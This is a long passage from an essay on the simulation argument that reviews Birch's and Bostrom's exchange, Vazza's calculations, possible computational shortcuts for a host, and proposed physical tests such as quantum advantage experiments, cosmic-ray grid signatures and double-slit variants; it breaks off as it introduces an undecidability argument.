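Jonathan Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, asks why we should trust our evidence about computers but not our evidence that we are unsimulated. Bostrom needs good evidence about the physical limits of computation to reach the trilemma. His indifference principle also requires that our evidence leave open whether we are simulated, so it cannot show even that we have two real human hands. But most people's grounds for believing in their hands are at least as good as their grounds for believing that planet-sized computers are possible. If so, anyone who knows enough physics to reach the trilemma also knows that they have real hands, and therefore that they are not simulated.

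Bostrom could accept that our evidence does show we are unsimulated. The trilemma would still hold, but we could no longer learn anything about ourselves from it. Even if nearly everyone with experiences like ours were simulated, we could be confident that we were among the exceptions. Birch thinks this reply would be an admission of defeat.

### Bostrom's two conditionals

Bostrom replies that we don't have to know whether we are simulated. If we are, the underlying reality permits simulations and contains at least one, and he says the third claim of the trilemma is then true. If we are not, we can take our evidence about computers at face value, and the original reasoning applies. He concludes that the trilemma holds either way.

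Whether the third claim follows from our being simulated depends on how it is worded. In the FAQ, the claim is that "we are almost certainly living in a computer simulation". In the conclusion of the 2003 paper, it is that the fraction of people like us who are simulated is very close to one, which does not follow from our being simulated. Suppose half of all civilizations mature, half of those want to simulate their ancestors, and the simulators' physics is so unfavourable that each can manage only one run. By Bostrom's formula, 20% of people would then be simulated. We could be among them even though all three claims were false. Birch imagines an even less favourable case, in which simulating one person takes a computer the size of a galaxy.

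The two conditionals therefore establish only that either at least one of the trilemma's three claims is true or we are simulated. This weaker, four-part claim may still be enough for Bostrom's purposes. Chalmers points out that the original reasoning never quite supported the trilemma in its "almost certainly" form either. It supports instead high confidence that either something keeps simulated people from being numerous or we are simulated.

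That conclusion follows from the weaker claim if we add the indifference principle. The conclusion would be false only if we were unsimulated and nothing kept simulated people from being numerous. But if we are unsimulated, our physics is sound, so simulated people would then vastly outnumber everyone else, and the principle makes it very unlikely that we would be in the minority. Someone who gives a 70% probability to the first two claims of the trilemma would still have to give about 30% to being simulated. This argument works only if the simulated majority have the same kind of evidence about computers as we do.

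### What simulated people would see

Birch illustrates this condition by changing Bostrom's DNA example. Suppose you are told that 60% of people carry a certain stretch of DNA, but only non-carriers reliably hear the truth. Birch argues that you no longer have any reason to be at least 60% confident that you carry it.

Whether he is right depends on what carriers hear. Suppose the true share is equally likely to be 60% or 20%, and you hear 60%. If everyone hears the truth, you should be 60% confident that you are a carrier. If carriers always hear 60%, you should be 67% confident. If carriers hear a random whole number from 1 to 100, you should be only 2% confident, because almost everyone who hears 60% is a non-carrier.

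If simulators invented physical laws at random, few simulated people would see laws like ours, which allow enormous computers, so seeing them would be evidence that we are not simulated. If simulators copied the physics of their own world, our evidence would be about as common among simulated people as among their unsimulated ancestors.

Birch accepts that we could doubt our beliefs about our bodies while trusting our physics if simulated and unsimulated people had equally accurate evidence about computing. Suppose you might be a person or a brain in a vat whose experiences match that person's except for the colour of bananas. Not knowing which you are should make you doubt your beliefs about bananas, but not about anything else. Birch, however, sees no reason to think simulators would avoid misleading people about the laws of physics.

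A simulator who wants an ancestor-simulation to reproduce the history of physics has a reason to copy the host's physics, since the simulated physicists have to find what the real ones found. Even if a civilization ran two million ancestor-simulations and only one in a thousand had accurate physics, there would be 2,000 simulated histories with accurate physics for each real one. Bostrom's reply therefore works fairly well for ancestor-simulations, but it does not help with simulators who invent worlds unlike their own. He says in the FAQ that he concentrates on ancestor-simulations because the method is more solid there.

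We might avoid this assumption by using the computers around us to set a minimum for the host, since a virtual machine cannot outperform the computer that runs it. Chalmers reasons this way against Tegmark, arguing that if our world can support simulations, so can any world that contains it. Birch answers that simulators could make a powerful machine look possible without providing one, just by giving one observer the right experiences. Nobody has built a planet-sized computer, and we have only inferred from apparent laws of physics that someone could. The only thing a simulated person can be sure of about the simulators' computers is that at least one civilization could run at least one simulation of this kind.

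Chalmers also has a more direct answer to Besnard and Birch. He argues that if our evidence about computing power is badly misleading, we are probably simulated, because a simulation is the most likely explanation. If the evidence isn't badly misleading, the original argument applies. The first claim is doubtful, because physicists and engineers can be wrong in ordinary ways. For example, planet-sized computers might turn out to be impossible to cool or build even in an unsimulated world. Chalmers still lists the computing power that simulations need among the things that could prevent them.

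Wolfgang Schwarz (2026), in a blog post called *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, thinks the indifference principle is at fault. He compares simulated people with Boltzmann brains, which are brains that form from random movements of matter and have experiences just like ours. If physics implies that there are many Boltzmann brains, the principle implies that each of us is probably one. But the same physics says that we live on a planet, which would be false of a Boltzmann brain. We must give up either the physics or the principle, and Schwarz gives up the principle. He holds that scenarios in which our scientific methods fail deserve almost no probability to begin with.

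He concedes that if Chalmers is right that simulated people have true beliefs about their trees and tables, then being simulated would make only our negative conclusions unreliable, such as the conclusion that there is no further layer of reality. An argument based entirely on positive findings would then not undermine itself. Bostrom's premise is roughly positive, since he needs computers to be capable of at least a certain amount of computation. Vazza needs the negative claim that no computer could do more than a certain amount, and in a simulated world that claim might hold only for the computers inside it.

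### A million imagined universes

Vazza used a computer to generate a million imaginary universes at random and look for ones in which a host could simulate the Earth. All of them kept our physical laws, but six constants varied: the strength of gravity, the speed of light, Planck's constant, Boltzmann's constant, the mass of the proton, and the Hubble constant, from which Vazza calculates a universe's age. Each constant could range over 40 powers of ten around its real value in the preprint, but 20 in the journal version. In every universe, the host had to run the coarser simulation of the Earth on the smallest black hole that could store it.

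A universe passed Vazza's test if a host there could simulate one second of our history in one second or less, using about one gigawatt, the output of a modern nuclear reactor. Because seconds and gigawatts might mean little in other universes, Vazza redefined the second as a fixed fraction of the universe's age, about 3 × 10^-18, and the gigawatt as the power from converting 6.6 × 10^18 protons to energy in each rescaled second.

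Vazza found many combinations that passed, all with constants that differ from ours by many powers of ten. Some constants had to change together. Faster light makes the black hole hotter and its computing quicker, so Planck's constant can be larger. The limit on power means that if light is ten times faster, gravity must be a thousand times stronger, unless the proton's mass also changes. Vazza does not try to establish whether these universes could contain life or whether the combinations make sense in known physics.

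Vazza's formulas suggest that the host's physics need not resemble ours. Because of the rescaling, whether a universe could host the simulation depends on only two ratios. The first is the universe's age divided by the Planck time. This ratio would have to be at least 3 × 10^15 times larger than in our universe for the host to run fast enough, and nothing obvious rules that out. The second is the proton's mass divided by the Planck mass, which is about 0.00002 grams and is calculated from the speed of light, Planck's constant and the strength of gravity.

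With our constants, a host running in real time would exceed the one-gigawatt limit by more than 55 powers of ten, and only a heavier proton, relative to the Planck mass, could bring it within the limit. Our proton has about 10^-19 of the Planck mass, but a proton in the host's universe would need more than 10^36 times the Planck mass. Under the laws that Vazza keeps, any particle much heavier than the Planck mass would be a black hole, so these universes could not contain ordinary atoms or engineers. A host that computed reversibly might meet the power limit without such heavy protons.

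Vazza had to assume that the host's laws have the same form as ours, because otherwise there would have been nothing to calculate. The limits on storage and speed and the minimum energy for erasing a bit are all formulas from our physics, and the program could only change the numbers in them. The million universes therefore could not include one where erasing information took no energy or signals had no speed limit. Vazza calls it an impossible task to say anything consistent about the different physics of another universe.

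To illustrate this, Vazza imagines conscious creatures living inside the video game *Pac-Man*. They would know nothing of gravity or a third dimension, and would probably measure energy in Power Pellets, the large dots that Pac-Man eats. Even if they found the smallest units of their world and correctly guessed that it was a simulation, they could never work out how our universe works. One could add that a physicist in the maze might correctly prove that no machine made of dots and pellets could run *Pac-Man*, but the proof would not apply to the arcade machine.

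Aaronson makes a related point about theories on which physics is uncomputable, meaning that no ordinary computer could work out what happens, even with unlimited time. He doesn't believe these theories, but says that if one were true, a larger universe with uncomputable physics could still simulate ours. We would learn a great deal about what any host must be like, but not whether one exists.

### What this means for anyone trying to exploit a host

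Someone who wants to overload an ordinary computer can find out how fast it is and how much memory it has. Someone inside a simulation can count the operations performed there but cannot compare the total with the host's capacity. A calculation of 10^40 operations might use most of the host's resources or a negligible part of them. Even the count may be misleading, because an operation is an elementary step only for computers that work as ours do. Under other physics, the host might finish in one step what would take our machines longer than the age of the universe, and it might be slow at something our machines do quickly.

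The same ignorance makes it hard to know what would break the host. The overheating that revealed Newway's computer to Moravec's Cellticks is a hazard for machines that store data in matter and give off heat, and the host may not be such a machine. Hotz thinks a hacker would need a complete theory of physics, but if we are simulated, even that theory would describe only the rules the host applies to us. It might not cover the rules the host itself obeys, just as someone could know every rule of chess without knowing what the board is made of.

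We could infer more about the host if we lived in an ancestor-simulation, because its simulators would probably share our physics. Lloyd's limits on computation would then apply to their computers, and the host would have to give off heat whenever it erased data. But we still would not know the host's size or design, and physics alone would not let us predict which programs would crash it.

Our ignorance of the host's physics also weakens some reassurances. Bostrom says simulators could easily simulate our present computers in detail because our computing power is "negligible by posthuman standards". He bases those standards on what a mature civilization could build under our physics. If the host's physics is different, we know only that the host's computer has handled everything we have done so far.

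## Can detail be left out when people run experiments and computers?

Simulators can run more worlds if each one leaves out detail that nobody inside would miss, whatever physics the host obeys. Bostrom argues that electron microscopes pose little problem for them, because the viewer usually cannot check whether the image is consistent with the unobserved parts of the microscopic world. His exception for computers also covers any device that people design to turn unobserved microscopic events into results they can verify.

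### Answers that people can check

Suppose somebody asks a computer for the prime factors of 8,633. Electrons move through many switches that nobody is watching, and the screen shows 89 and 97, which anyone can check by multiplying them on paper. If the host had ignored the switches and displayed a plausible pair, such as 83 and 103, the product would be 8,549. No other pair of primes multiplies to 8,633, so the host has to find 89 and 97 or interfere with everyone who checks.

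Factoring a number this small takes almost no work. For numbers hundreds of digits long, multiplying is still easy, but nobody has published a way for ordinary computers to find the factors in a reasonable time. The host can choose whichever image of a crystal takes the least work, because people would accept countless versions, but the factoring problem has only one acceptable answer.

The host has an advantage over us in factoring the large numbers used in encryption. Encryption software makes these numbers by multiplying two primes, and the host stores the memory of the simulated computer that does this, so it could look up the primes. It would have to do the full computation only for a number whose factors no person or computer in the simulation had ever held.

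*Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis* (Neukart, Indset and colleagues, 2022) summarizes a broader objection from the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder. She asks what algorithm could identify conscious observers, work out what they intend to look at, and fill in the detail without creating an inconsistency they could observe. She points to climate models, whose grid cells are tens of kilometres wide. Small-scale weather affects large-scale weather, so modellers have to approximate the effects of anything smaller than a cell. They get this roughly right only because they can compare the results with observations.

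A host would not have to get the weather exactly right. Weather is so sensitive to small disturbances that nobody inside could work out what it should have been on a given day, so a host could invent a storm without contradicting any evidence. Hossenfelder's objection is more serious for laboratories, where the invented detail has to obey laws that physicists have measured very precisely, whatever combination of instruments they choose. Nobody knows how to write a program that does this, though Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence could.

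### Can a host skip the work of a program?

The amount of computation a host needs to simulate a computer depends on the level of detail. Gwern Branwen's *Simulation Inferences* illustrates this with emulators, which are programs that imitate one machine on another. An early emulator of a Nintendo games console needed only a 25 MHz processor, but it was somewhat inaccurate and the games had to be modified. A much more accurate one needs 1,600 MHz. An emulation of the 1972 game *Pong* down to its transistors runs at no more than ten frames per second on a 3,000 MHz processor. A host could therefore save a lot of computation by imitating a chip's instructions and ignoring its transistors, but it would still have to carry out every instruction.

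Branwen doubts that a host could generally do better. People inside could run simulations of their own, or bury a program under layers of other software, such as an interpreter running on a virtual machine running on another operating system. To avoid the work, the host would have to work out what the program does despite the layers. Branwen writes that doing this in general "would seem to be a violation of Rice's Theorem".

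The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved this theorem in the early 1950s. It concerns what programs do, not how their code is written. If a question about behaviour has the answer yes for some programs and no for others, such as whether a program ever prints the number 7, then no single procedure can answer it correctly for every program. Such a procedure could also be used to tell whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing had already proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. For example, suppose we write a program that runs another program without showing its output and then prints 7. The first program prints 7 if and only if the other one stops.

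The theorem allows many shortcuts in particular cases. Suppose a program adds up all the whole numbers from 1 to a billion. Some compilers, the tools that turn programmers' code into machine instructions, replace the billion additions with a formula, n(n + 1)/2, and get 500,000,000,500,000,000 almost at once. Branwen suggests wasting the simulators' computing power by testing Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, on one number after another. Simulators who had a proof could report that each test succeeded without running any of them.

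Rice's theorem is about what a program would do given unlimited time, but people inside see only what it has done so far, which the host can always find out by running the program for the same number of steps. The host wants the same result in fewer steps, and the time hierarchy theorem is more relevant to that. It implies that for some problems, on a given kind of machine, no program can take far fewer than a certain number of steps as the inputs get larger. But the theorem applies to a problem as a whole, and a host might already have stored the answer to any one instance.

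Adding layers of software also doesn't increase the host's work per simulated second. Each layer slows the program down for the people running it, but a chip that performs three billion steps a second still performs three billion when it runs six layers. The layers only make it harder for the host to reduce its work.

Without understanding a program, the host could save work by putting off its computation until somebody looked at the output, which programmers call lazy evaluation. Branwen points out that people could run every possible program, even though many never stop, by running a step of the first program, then a step each of the first and second, and so on. If nobody ever read most of the output, the host would never have to produce that part, and would only have to fake the machine's heat and use of electricity. Branwen lists lazy evaluation among the ways simulators might cheat,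 together with storing results for reuse. Hashlife, Bill Gosper's program for the Game of Life, stores the outcomes of patterns that recur and can then jump ahead over vast numbers of steps. A host could similarly reuse stored results for a million phones running the same code on the same data.

### If simulated people compute as much as their simulators

In *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation*, the computer scientists Alexandre Bibeau-Delisle and Gilles Brassard argue that Bostrom underestimates the computation needed to simulate people's surroundings. He is right that the senses take in little information, but the host has to work out which information to supply. They compare his reasoning to saying that chess is easy to solve because a game has only three possible results.

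They therefore add two terms to the count of simulated people. One is the computation that a person's surroundings need, in units of the computation one brain needs. The other is efficiency, the number of simulated operations the host produces for each operation it performs. They expect simulators to vary the level of detail, so our experiments on microscopic physics would make the host do more work. But the surroundings need much more computation when simulated people build powerful computers and run simulations of their own.

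Suppose that, averaged over a civilization's whole history, each person sets aside enough computing to run a million brains. If the surroundings took no computation, there would be a million simulated people for each real one. But if the simulated people do the same, each needs one brain's worth of computing plus a million more for the simulations they run. The same budget then supports less than one simulated person for each real one. At 50% efficiency, there would be at most half a simulated person per real person at the first level, a quarter at the second and an eighth at the third, and the total across all levels would never exceed one. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard conclude that the fraction of people who are simulated cannot exceed the efficiency, which they think is probably below 50%.

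The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that simulated people reach their simulators' level of technology. Bostrom's ancestor-simulations cover people who lived before their civilization matured. By ending each run at that point, simulators could avoid simulating their subjects' most powerful computers and still produce enormous numbers of people like us. The argument also requires an efficiency below 1, which holds only if the host cannot take shortcuts. Reusing stored results could push the efficiency above 1 for repetitive work, though nobody knows how to do that for billions of different minds.

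Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard also estimate that matter with the mass of a brain could in principle perform about 10^34 times as many operations as the brain does. Designers who wanted an entertaining world that took little computing would be unlikely to give its matter so much capacity. The researchers therefore think that, if we are simulated, the simulators more likely copied physical laws like their own.

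### The quantum Hall effect and the headlines

Detail is hardest to leave out where quantum mechanics matters. A qubit is the quantum version of a bit and can be in a combination of 0 and 1. An exact description of several qubits needs a number, called an amplitude, for every possible string of 0s and 1s, so each added qubit doubles the number of amplitudes. Describing 65 qubits takes about 3.7 × 10^19 of them.

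Physicists often avoid this growth with quantum Monte Carlo, a family of methods for ordinary computers. These methods turn the quantum system into a large collection of classical configurations, each with a weight, and sample them at random. This works well when no weight is negative. For some systems, though, weights are negative or complex and the contributions nearly cancel, so a reliable answer requires enormous samples. Describing the system in different variables sometimes removes this "sign problem".

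Ringel and Kovrizhin (2017), in *Quantized gravitational responses, the sign problem, and quantum complexity*, proved that no such description exists for some systems, as long as each new variable depends only on particles near one another. Their main example is the fractional quantum Hall effect, which appears in thin layers of very cold particles in a strong magnetic field. In most fractional quantum Hall states, disturbances travel along each edge of the layer in one direction only. They showed that if all the weights were positive or zero, every disturbance would have a partner travelling the other way along the same edge. These states have no such partners, so the weights cannot all be positive or zero.

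Ringel and Kovrizhin never mention the simulation hypothesis, though one social media post about their paper, collected by Altmetric, a service that tracks mentions of research, announced that "we are probably not living in a computer simulation". They describe the search for an obstruction to classical simulation as a "rather ill-defined task", so they chose the narrower question of Monte Carlo methods. They also set aside versions of Monte Carlo that use nonlocal variables. They remark that tensor networks, another family of methods, struggle with the same states, but this is far from proving that every method on an ordinary computer must fail.

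Even such a proof would not settle the matter, because the host does not need to simulate the particles. In a quantum Hall experiment, the most striking result is a conductance that levels off at exact fractions of a fixed value. A host could take those fractions from a table and add some noise. *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020) argues more generally that a convincing simulation may not need quantum-level detail, and suggests that physical arguments therefore cannot convincingly refute Bostrom's argument.

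The host could also be a quantum computer. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard cite Ringel and Kovrizhin's result as a reason to expect that it is one. They assume that quantum computers could simulate all our physics efficiently, but acknowledge that this might be false if the world has no smallest scale or if gravity goes beyond quantum mechanics. Hossenfelder raises the same problem with gravity: "Nobody really knows how to put general relativity on a quantum computer." But no experiment has required a combined theory of gravity and quantum mechanics. Physicists already solve the equations of general relativity approximately on ordinary computers, and a host could handle gravity that way and everything else on quantum hardware.

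### What quantum computers would require

A table of known results doesn't help a simulator when someone runs a new random circuit, a random sequence of operations on qubits, on a quantum computer. *A verifiable quantum advantage* (Mi and Kechedzhi, 2025) describes one such experiment, which Google calls Quantum Echoes. The team ran a random circuit on 65 qubits, disturbed one qubit, ran the circuit backwards and then repeated the round trip. Measuring a qubit at the end, over many runs, gave a number that is sensitive to how the disturbance spread. According to *Quantum Advantage* (2026), each circuit took 2.1 hours, against an estimated 3.2 years on Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment* (Bermejo, Villalong and colleagues, 2026) tests a simulation method that had been used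 to refute earlier claims of quantum advantage. With moderate resources, the method failed even on circuits of 23 qubits.

The experiment is beyond our ordinary computers, but not beyond the host Bostrom describes. Frontier performs about 10^18 operations a second, or roughly 10^26 in 3.2 years. By Bostrom's higher figure, simulating the brains of everyone alive takes eight times that many operations every second.

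Larger quantum computers could change this. Bostrom's planet-sized computer would need more than five months to track every amplitude of 150 qubits and update each one 10,000 times. For 160 qubits, it would need more than 450 years. A classical host under our physics could not keep up with a reliable quantum computer of that size unless the simulators knew a much better method.

The host might also cheat by inventing a number. Mi and Kechedzhi call their result verifiable because another quantum computer, or a suitable system in nature, would give the same number. Those would be inside the simulation too, so the host could store the invented number and produce it again for the second machine. Bermejo and colleagues note that the average and spread of these numbers over many circuits are easy to calculate, so the host could even give the invented numbers the right statistics. They would go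 undetected until somebody calculated the true values on an ordinary computer.

In *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation*, published on 30 July 2026, IBM reported calculations that it considered both trustworthy and beyond classical methods. Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, explain how the IBM team gathered evidence that its results were accurate. They built a 64-qubit circuit from Clifford gates, quantum operations that ordinary computers can simulate easily, and measured how accurately the machine ran it. Then they inserted 314 T gates, which make simulation hard, only where they would not disturb the machine's error checks. This let them show that the harder circuit had a fidelity of at least 0.349, where 1 is perfect. They collected 1,389 samples of its output in 14.5 minutes and judged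 the task infeasible for existing classical algorithms.

By November, Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, had produced as many samples in about the same time on eight graphics processors, with a fidelity of at least 0.908. The experimenters had estimated that classical methods would take up to 10^25 seconds for another IBM circuit, with 70 qubits and no T gates, but Qiu and colleagues took 21 minutes. Half of that circuit's output bits were fair coin flips, which need no simulation, and the other half could be calculated within the memory of two processors. Estimates of how much computation a host would need to simulate an experiment therefore depend on the best method people have found, and simulators may know better ones.

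Qiu and colleagues also scored IBM's samples against the exact probabilities, on a scale where random guessing averages 0 and a perfect machine averages 1. The samples scored 0.39 for the 64-qubit circuit and 0.47 for the 70-qubit one. If the host had filled in random strings when the experiments ran, they would have scored close to 0. If we are simulated, either the host worked out the noisy quantum results before anyone could check them, or the simulators went back and corrected them.

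The claims from two other experiments rest on proofs, so they do not depend on anyone's failure to find a better algorithm. In *Demonstrating an unconditional separation between quantum and classical information resources*, Kretschmer, Grewal and colleagues (2025) stored a state in 12 qubits and then measured it in one of many ways, chosen at random. They proved that a classical memory would need at least 62 bits to do as well, and showed that 382 are enough. But the proof assumes that whoever fills the memory does not know which measurement is coming, whereas the host can wait until the choice is made and then calculate the outcome.

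*Unconditional and exponentially large violation of classicality* (Benedetti, Marin-Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment based on a game. A referee secretly picks a rule that splits all strings of a given length into two equal halves, and sends the player a quantum state that combines every string in one half. The player must reply with a string from the other half, which the referee checks by seeing whether the sum of some of its bits is odd or even. A classical player can only read one string from the state and send back a different one, which is hardly better than guessing, while an ideal quantum player wins every round. The experiment used up to 55 qubits, and a quantum strategy explains the scores. But the paper also shows that if the referee's device and the player's device collude, they can win every round without any quantum computing. A host could do the same, because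 it runs both devices and has the secret rule in its memory.

Researchers have also proposed hiding a secret in a quantum circuit so that an ordinary computer can check the output. But the host can read the secret, just as it can read the two primes somebody multiplied to make a large number. A harder test would be for a quantum computer to factor a number whose factors nobody in the simulation had ever known. Shor's algorithm does this efficiently in theory, and anyone could check the answer by multiplying. A classical host would need either a fast classical factoring method or a great deal of computing power. Qiu and colleagues noted in November 2026 that the error-corrected quantum computers needed for this test do not yet exist.

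A quantum host could simulate any of these experiments with very little computation. IBM's machine ran the 64-qubit circuit about 3.6 million times to get its 1,389 samples, because it discarded every run in which a check detected an error. Those runs used about 10 billion two-qubit operations. Even if error correction made each one take a thousand operations on the host, the total would be about the number needed to simulate one brain for a tenth of a second, by Bostrom's lower estimate.

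## Could anyone inside tell?

A host with enough computing resources to simulate our experiments might still leave traces of its methods in the results. Some physicists have proposed looking for such traces, and others think logic alone can show that we have no host. But designing a test requires guessing how the host works, so the result is mostly evidence about hosts that work that way.

### A grid behind the cosmic rays

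Physicists who study the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together, simulate regions of space a few femtometres across. A femtometre is 10^-13 centimetres, roughly the radius of a proton. They replace continuous space and time with a cubic grid and calculate the fields only at its points, which are usually about a tenth of a femtometre apart. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) asked what we would see if our whole universe were simulated this way, using the version of the method that takes the least computation.

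A grid cannot represent a wave shorter than two grid spacings, because such a wave would look the same as some longer wave at the grid points. Since particles with more energy have shorter wavelengths, the grid sets a maximum energy, which depends on direction. A wave travelling along the diagonal of the cubes can vary as fast as the grid allows along all three axes at once, while a wave travelling along an edge varies along only one. In Beane and colleagues' formula for particles such as photons, the maximum is about 50% higher along the diagonal. At a hundredth of the maximum, the two directions differ by only a few parts in a million, so the effect would be visible only in the most energetic particles we can observe.

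Those particles are cosmic rays. Ordinary physics predicts a limit on their energy, because protons above a certain energy collide with the faint radiation that fills space and slow down. Detectors have found that cosmic rays become much rarer at around that energy. If the grid's maximum were lower than this limit, we would not see particles with as much energy as we do. Beane and colleagues conclude that the grid spacing can be at most about 10^-12 femtometres, about 60 million times the Planck length. They put the ordinary limit at 6 × 10^20 electronvolts, whereas *The Search for Technosignatures* gives about 5 × 10^19. The lower figure would allow a spacing of about 4 × 10^-12 femtometres.

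If the spacing were close to this bound, the most energetic cosmic rays would arrive unevenly across the sky, in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube. *The Search for Technosignatures* still lists this as a sign astronomers might look for. If the grid were much finer, collisions with the background radiation would keep protons below the energy needed to reveal the grid.

According to Beane and colleagues, their low-computation grid would also slightly change how a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, responds to a magnetic field. In 2012 the measured value differed a little from the predicted one, and a grid could have explained the difference if its energy scale were about 3.6 × 10^16 electronvolts. But some cosmic rays carry more than a thousand times that energy, so the paper's bound rules out this explanation.

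Bostrom has two replies to the proposal. One is that physicists already use improved grid methods that remove such effects, so superintelligent simulators would be unlikely to use the crude version. Beane and colleagues agree that probably only the very earliest simulations of universes would lack these improvements, which add terms to the equations to cancel the largest errors. This reply defeats the muon test but is less damaging to the cosmic ray test, because the standard improvements do not remove the grid's maximum energy. Whatever corrections the simulators make, a grid of this kind must still be fine enough to represent the particles we detect.

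Bostrom's other reply, that a uniform grid covering the observable universe would be wildly wasteful, is harder to answer. Beane and colleagues say the computation for simulations of the strong force grows with the sixth power of the grid's fineness, so halving the spacing takes 64 times as much. Going from today's tenth of a femtometre to 10^-12 femtometres would multiply the computation by 10^66 without making the simulated region any larger. They expect our descendants to use grids that are finer only where they need to be. If simulators did that, or used no grid at all, cosmic rays might show no sign of the simulation.

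According to Neukart and colleagues, Hossenfelder says that attempts to reproduce nature with a step-by-step algorithm usually conflict with the symmetries of Einstein's theories, and that physicists have looked for signs of such steps and found none. In *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, Aaronson answers that these symmetries are no special obstacle. He cites work showing that a quantum computer can efficiently simulate some simple theories of particles on a grid, and says that nobody could tell the difference if the grid were fine enough. He adds that this work did not yet cover the theories that describe the known forces.

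A cubic pattern in the cosmic rays would be strong evidence that space has a grid. It would not show that anyone had built the grid, since physicists have also considered that space may naturally be like a crystal. If astronomers find no pattern, they can rule out uniform grids near the bound, but not finer grids, uneven ones or hosts that work in some other way.

### Does it matter whether anyone looks?

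In *On testing the simulation theory*, Campbell, Owhadi and colleagues (2017) assume that the host computes detail on demand, and propose using the double-slit experiment to detect this. When physicists send light or electrons through two narrow slits, stripes build up on a screen behind them, even if the particles go through one at a time. If a device detects which slit each particle uses, the stripes disappear. According to quantum theory, they disappear if the particle leaves any physical trace of its path, whether or not anyone could ever read it. Campbell and colleagues suspect that they disappear only if a record of the path is available when somebody looks at the screen.

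Their simplest test is to leave the detectors at the slits switched on but unplug the cables to the recorder. Campbell and colleagues predict stripes, while quantum theory predicts none. In another version, a computer saves the paths on one USB drive and the positions on the screen on another, and the experimenters repeat this for many pairs of drives. They then destroy half of the path drives at random before anybody looks at the data. If Campbell and colleagues are right, the data on a screen drive will show stripes only if the matching path drive was destroyed.

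That result would make it possible to send messages faster than light. Someone in Sydney could hold the path drives while a friend in London held the screen drives, and the person in Sydney could signal the friend by destroying drives or keeping them. Campbell and colleagues would not find this absurd, because they think distances inside a simulation need not limit the host. But it would contradict the principle that no signal can travel faster than light, which has held in every experiment so far.

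Another proposal uses pairs of photons. One photon hits the screen, and its partner carries information about which slit they came from. Mirrors send the partner at random either to a detector that reveals the path or to one of two detectors that erase the information. Physicists who have done this found stripes when they kept only the screen hits whose partners reached one particular erasing detector. Campbell and colleagues suggest using the position of the first photon to predict what will happen to its partner. They calculate that the partner's path will almost certainly be recorded if the first photon lands where the stripes should be darkest, and that the chance falls to one in three if it lands where they should be brightest.

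This calculation treats all the photons with erased partners as if they made a single set of stripes. The two erasing detectors give two sets, and the bright stripes of one fall on the dark stripes of the other. Added together, the two sets show no stripes, so the position of the first photon can't be used to predict whether the path will be erased.

The same problem affects their most elaborate test, in which an experimenter sees where a photon lands and later decides whether to record its partner's path. Campbell and colleagues correctly prove that the pattern on the screen cannot depend on the later decision, because the experimenter could always make the choice that contradicts the pattern. They say that only new results remain possible, and that a screen without stripes would strongly suggest a simulation. But quantum theory predicts that the unsorted photons will not make stripes, whatever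 the experimenter decides. The result would be informative only if stripes appeared when the experimenter waited to look and vanished when the experimenter looked early.

Campbell's supporters have announced experiments but no results. CUSAC's *New quantum experiments to test simulation hypothesis and its connection to consciousness* (2024) said that a team at California State Polytechnic University in Pomona was carrying out the first test, and mentioned another team at an unnamed Canadian university. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Thomas Warren Campbell*, the programme was still under way in April 2026. A contributor to the Physics Forums discussion *Variations of the Double Slit?* points out that physicists have already marked particles' paths without recording them, and saw no stripes.

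Even a host that computes detail on demand need not behave as Campbell and colleagues predict. It could wait until somebody opened a file and then calculate exactly what quantum theory requires, including the effect of an unplugged detector, because delaying a calculation does not change its result. The prediction also depends on the experimenters' minds being outside the simulation, like those of people playing a video game, so that the host may be unable to foresee their decisions. In Bostrom's argument, the simulators run the minds too.

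If stripes did appear with the cables unplugged, physicists would have to revise quantum theory, but they would not have to conclude that a computer was responsible. Another possible explanation is that consciousness affects quantum measurements, a view the physicist Eugene Wigner once held and later gave up. If no stripes appear, that counts against hosts that produce different results depending on who can look, but not against Bostrom's host.

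### What it means that nobody has seen a glitch

People might also find a glitch without looking for one. In *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, published in the philosophy journal *Analysis*, Harris considers what we should infer if nobody has ever found one. Harris supposes that simulated civilizations run their own simulations, creating many levels. Glitches should be more common at deeper levels because each programmer can make new mistakes, a fault in one world can cause faults in the worlds inside it, and nested simulations are more likely to exhaust the computing power underneath them. A world without glitches may therefore seem to be probably near the top.

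Harris replies that there may be so many more worlds at the deeper levels that most of the worlds without visible glitches are there. Suppose there are three levels, every civilization runs 100 simulations, and each level halves the share of worlds that are clean, meaning free of visible glitches. There would be 50 clean worlds at the first level, 2,500 at the second and 125,000 at the third, so 98% of them would be at the deepest level. If each level instead cut the clean share to a thousandth of what it was, about 90% of the clean worlds would be at the first level. Nobody knows these rates, so Harris concludes that the absence of glitches gives us no reason to think we are especially close to the top.

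Harris's argument is about which level we are on if we are simulated. How much the absence of glitches should lower our confidence that we are simulated at all depends on how often simulated people would notice one. Someone who starts out 50% confident of being simulated, and thinks that nine simulated worlds in ten would have shown an unmistakable glitch by now, should drop to about 9%. If only one in a hundred would have, they should stay close to 50%. Bostrom expects simulators to be able to hide their mistakes. If he is right, the rate is near zero, and the absence of glitches is almost no evidence against our being simulated.

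We might learn more by building simulations ourselves. Harris points out that if we ever ran one with conscious people in it, we would know that we did not live in a simulation too limited to support another. That would count against one version of the simulation hypothesis but in favour of another, in which the host has plenty of capacity. Neukart and colleagues propose creating a chain of simulations and watching how they develop. They expect that, if each world had the same physics as the one running it, the simulations would eventually run out of computing resources and stop unless someone outside intervened. This could teach us a great deal about the simulations we had built, but we would still have to guess whether our own simulators, if they exist, had built ours in the same way.

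### Does undecidability rule out a host?

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) claim to show, without an experiment, that the simulation hypothesis is logically impossible and that our universe is "definitely not a simulation".

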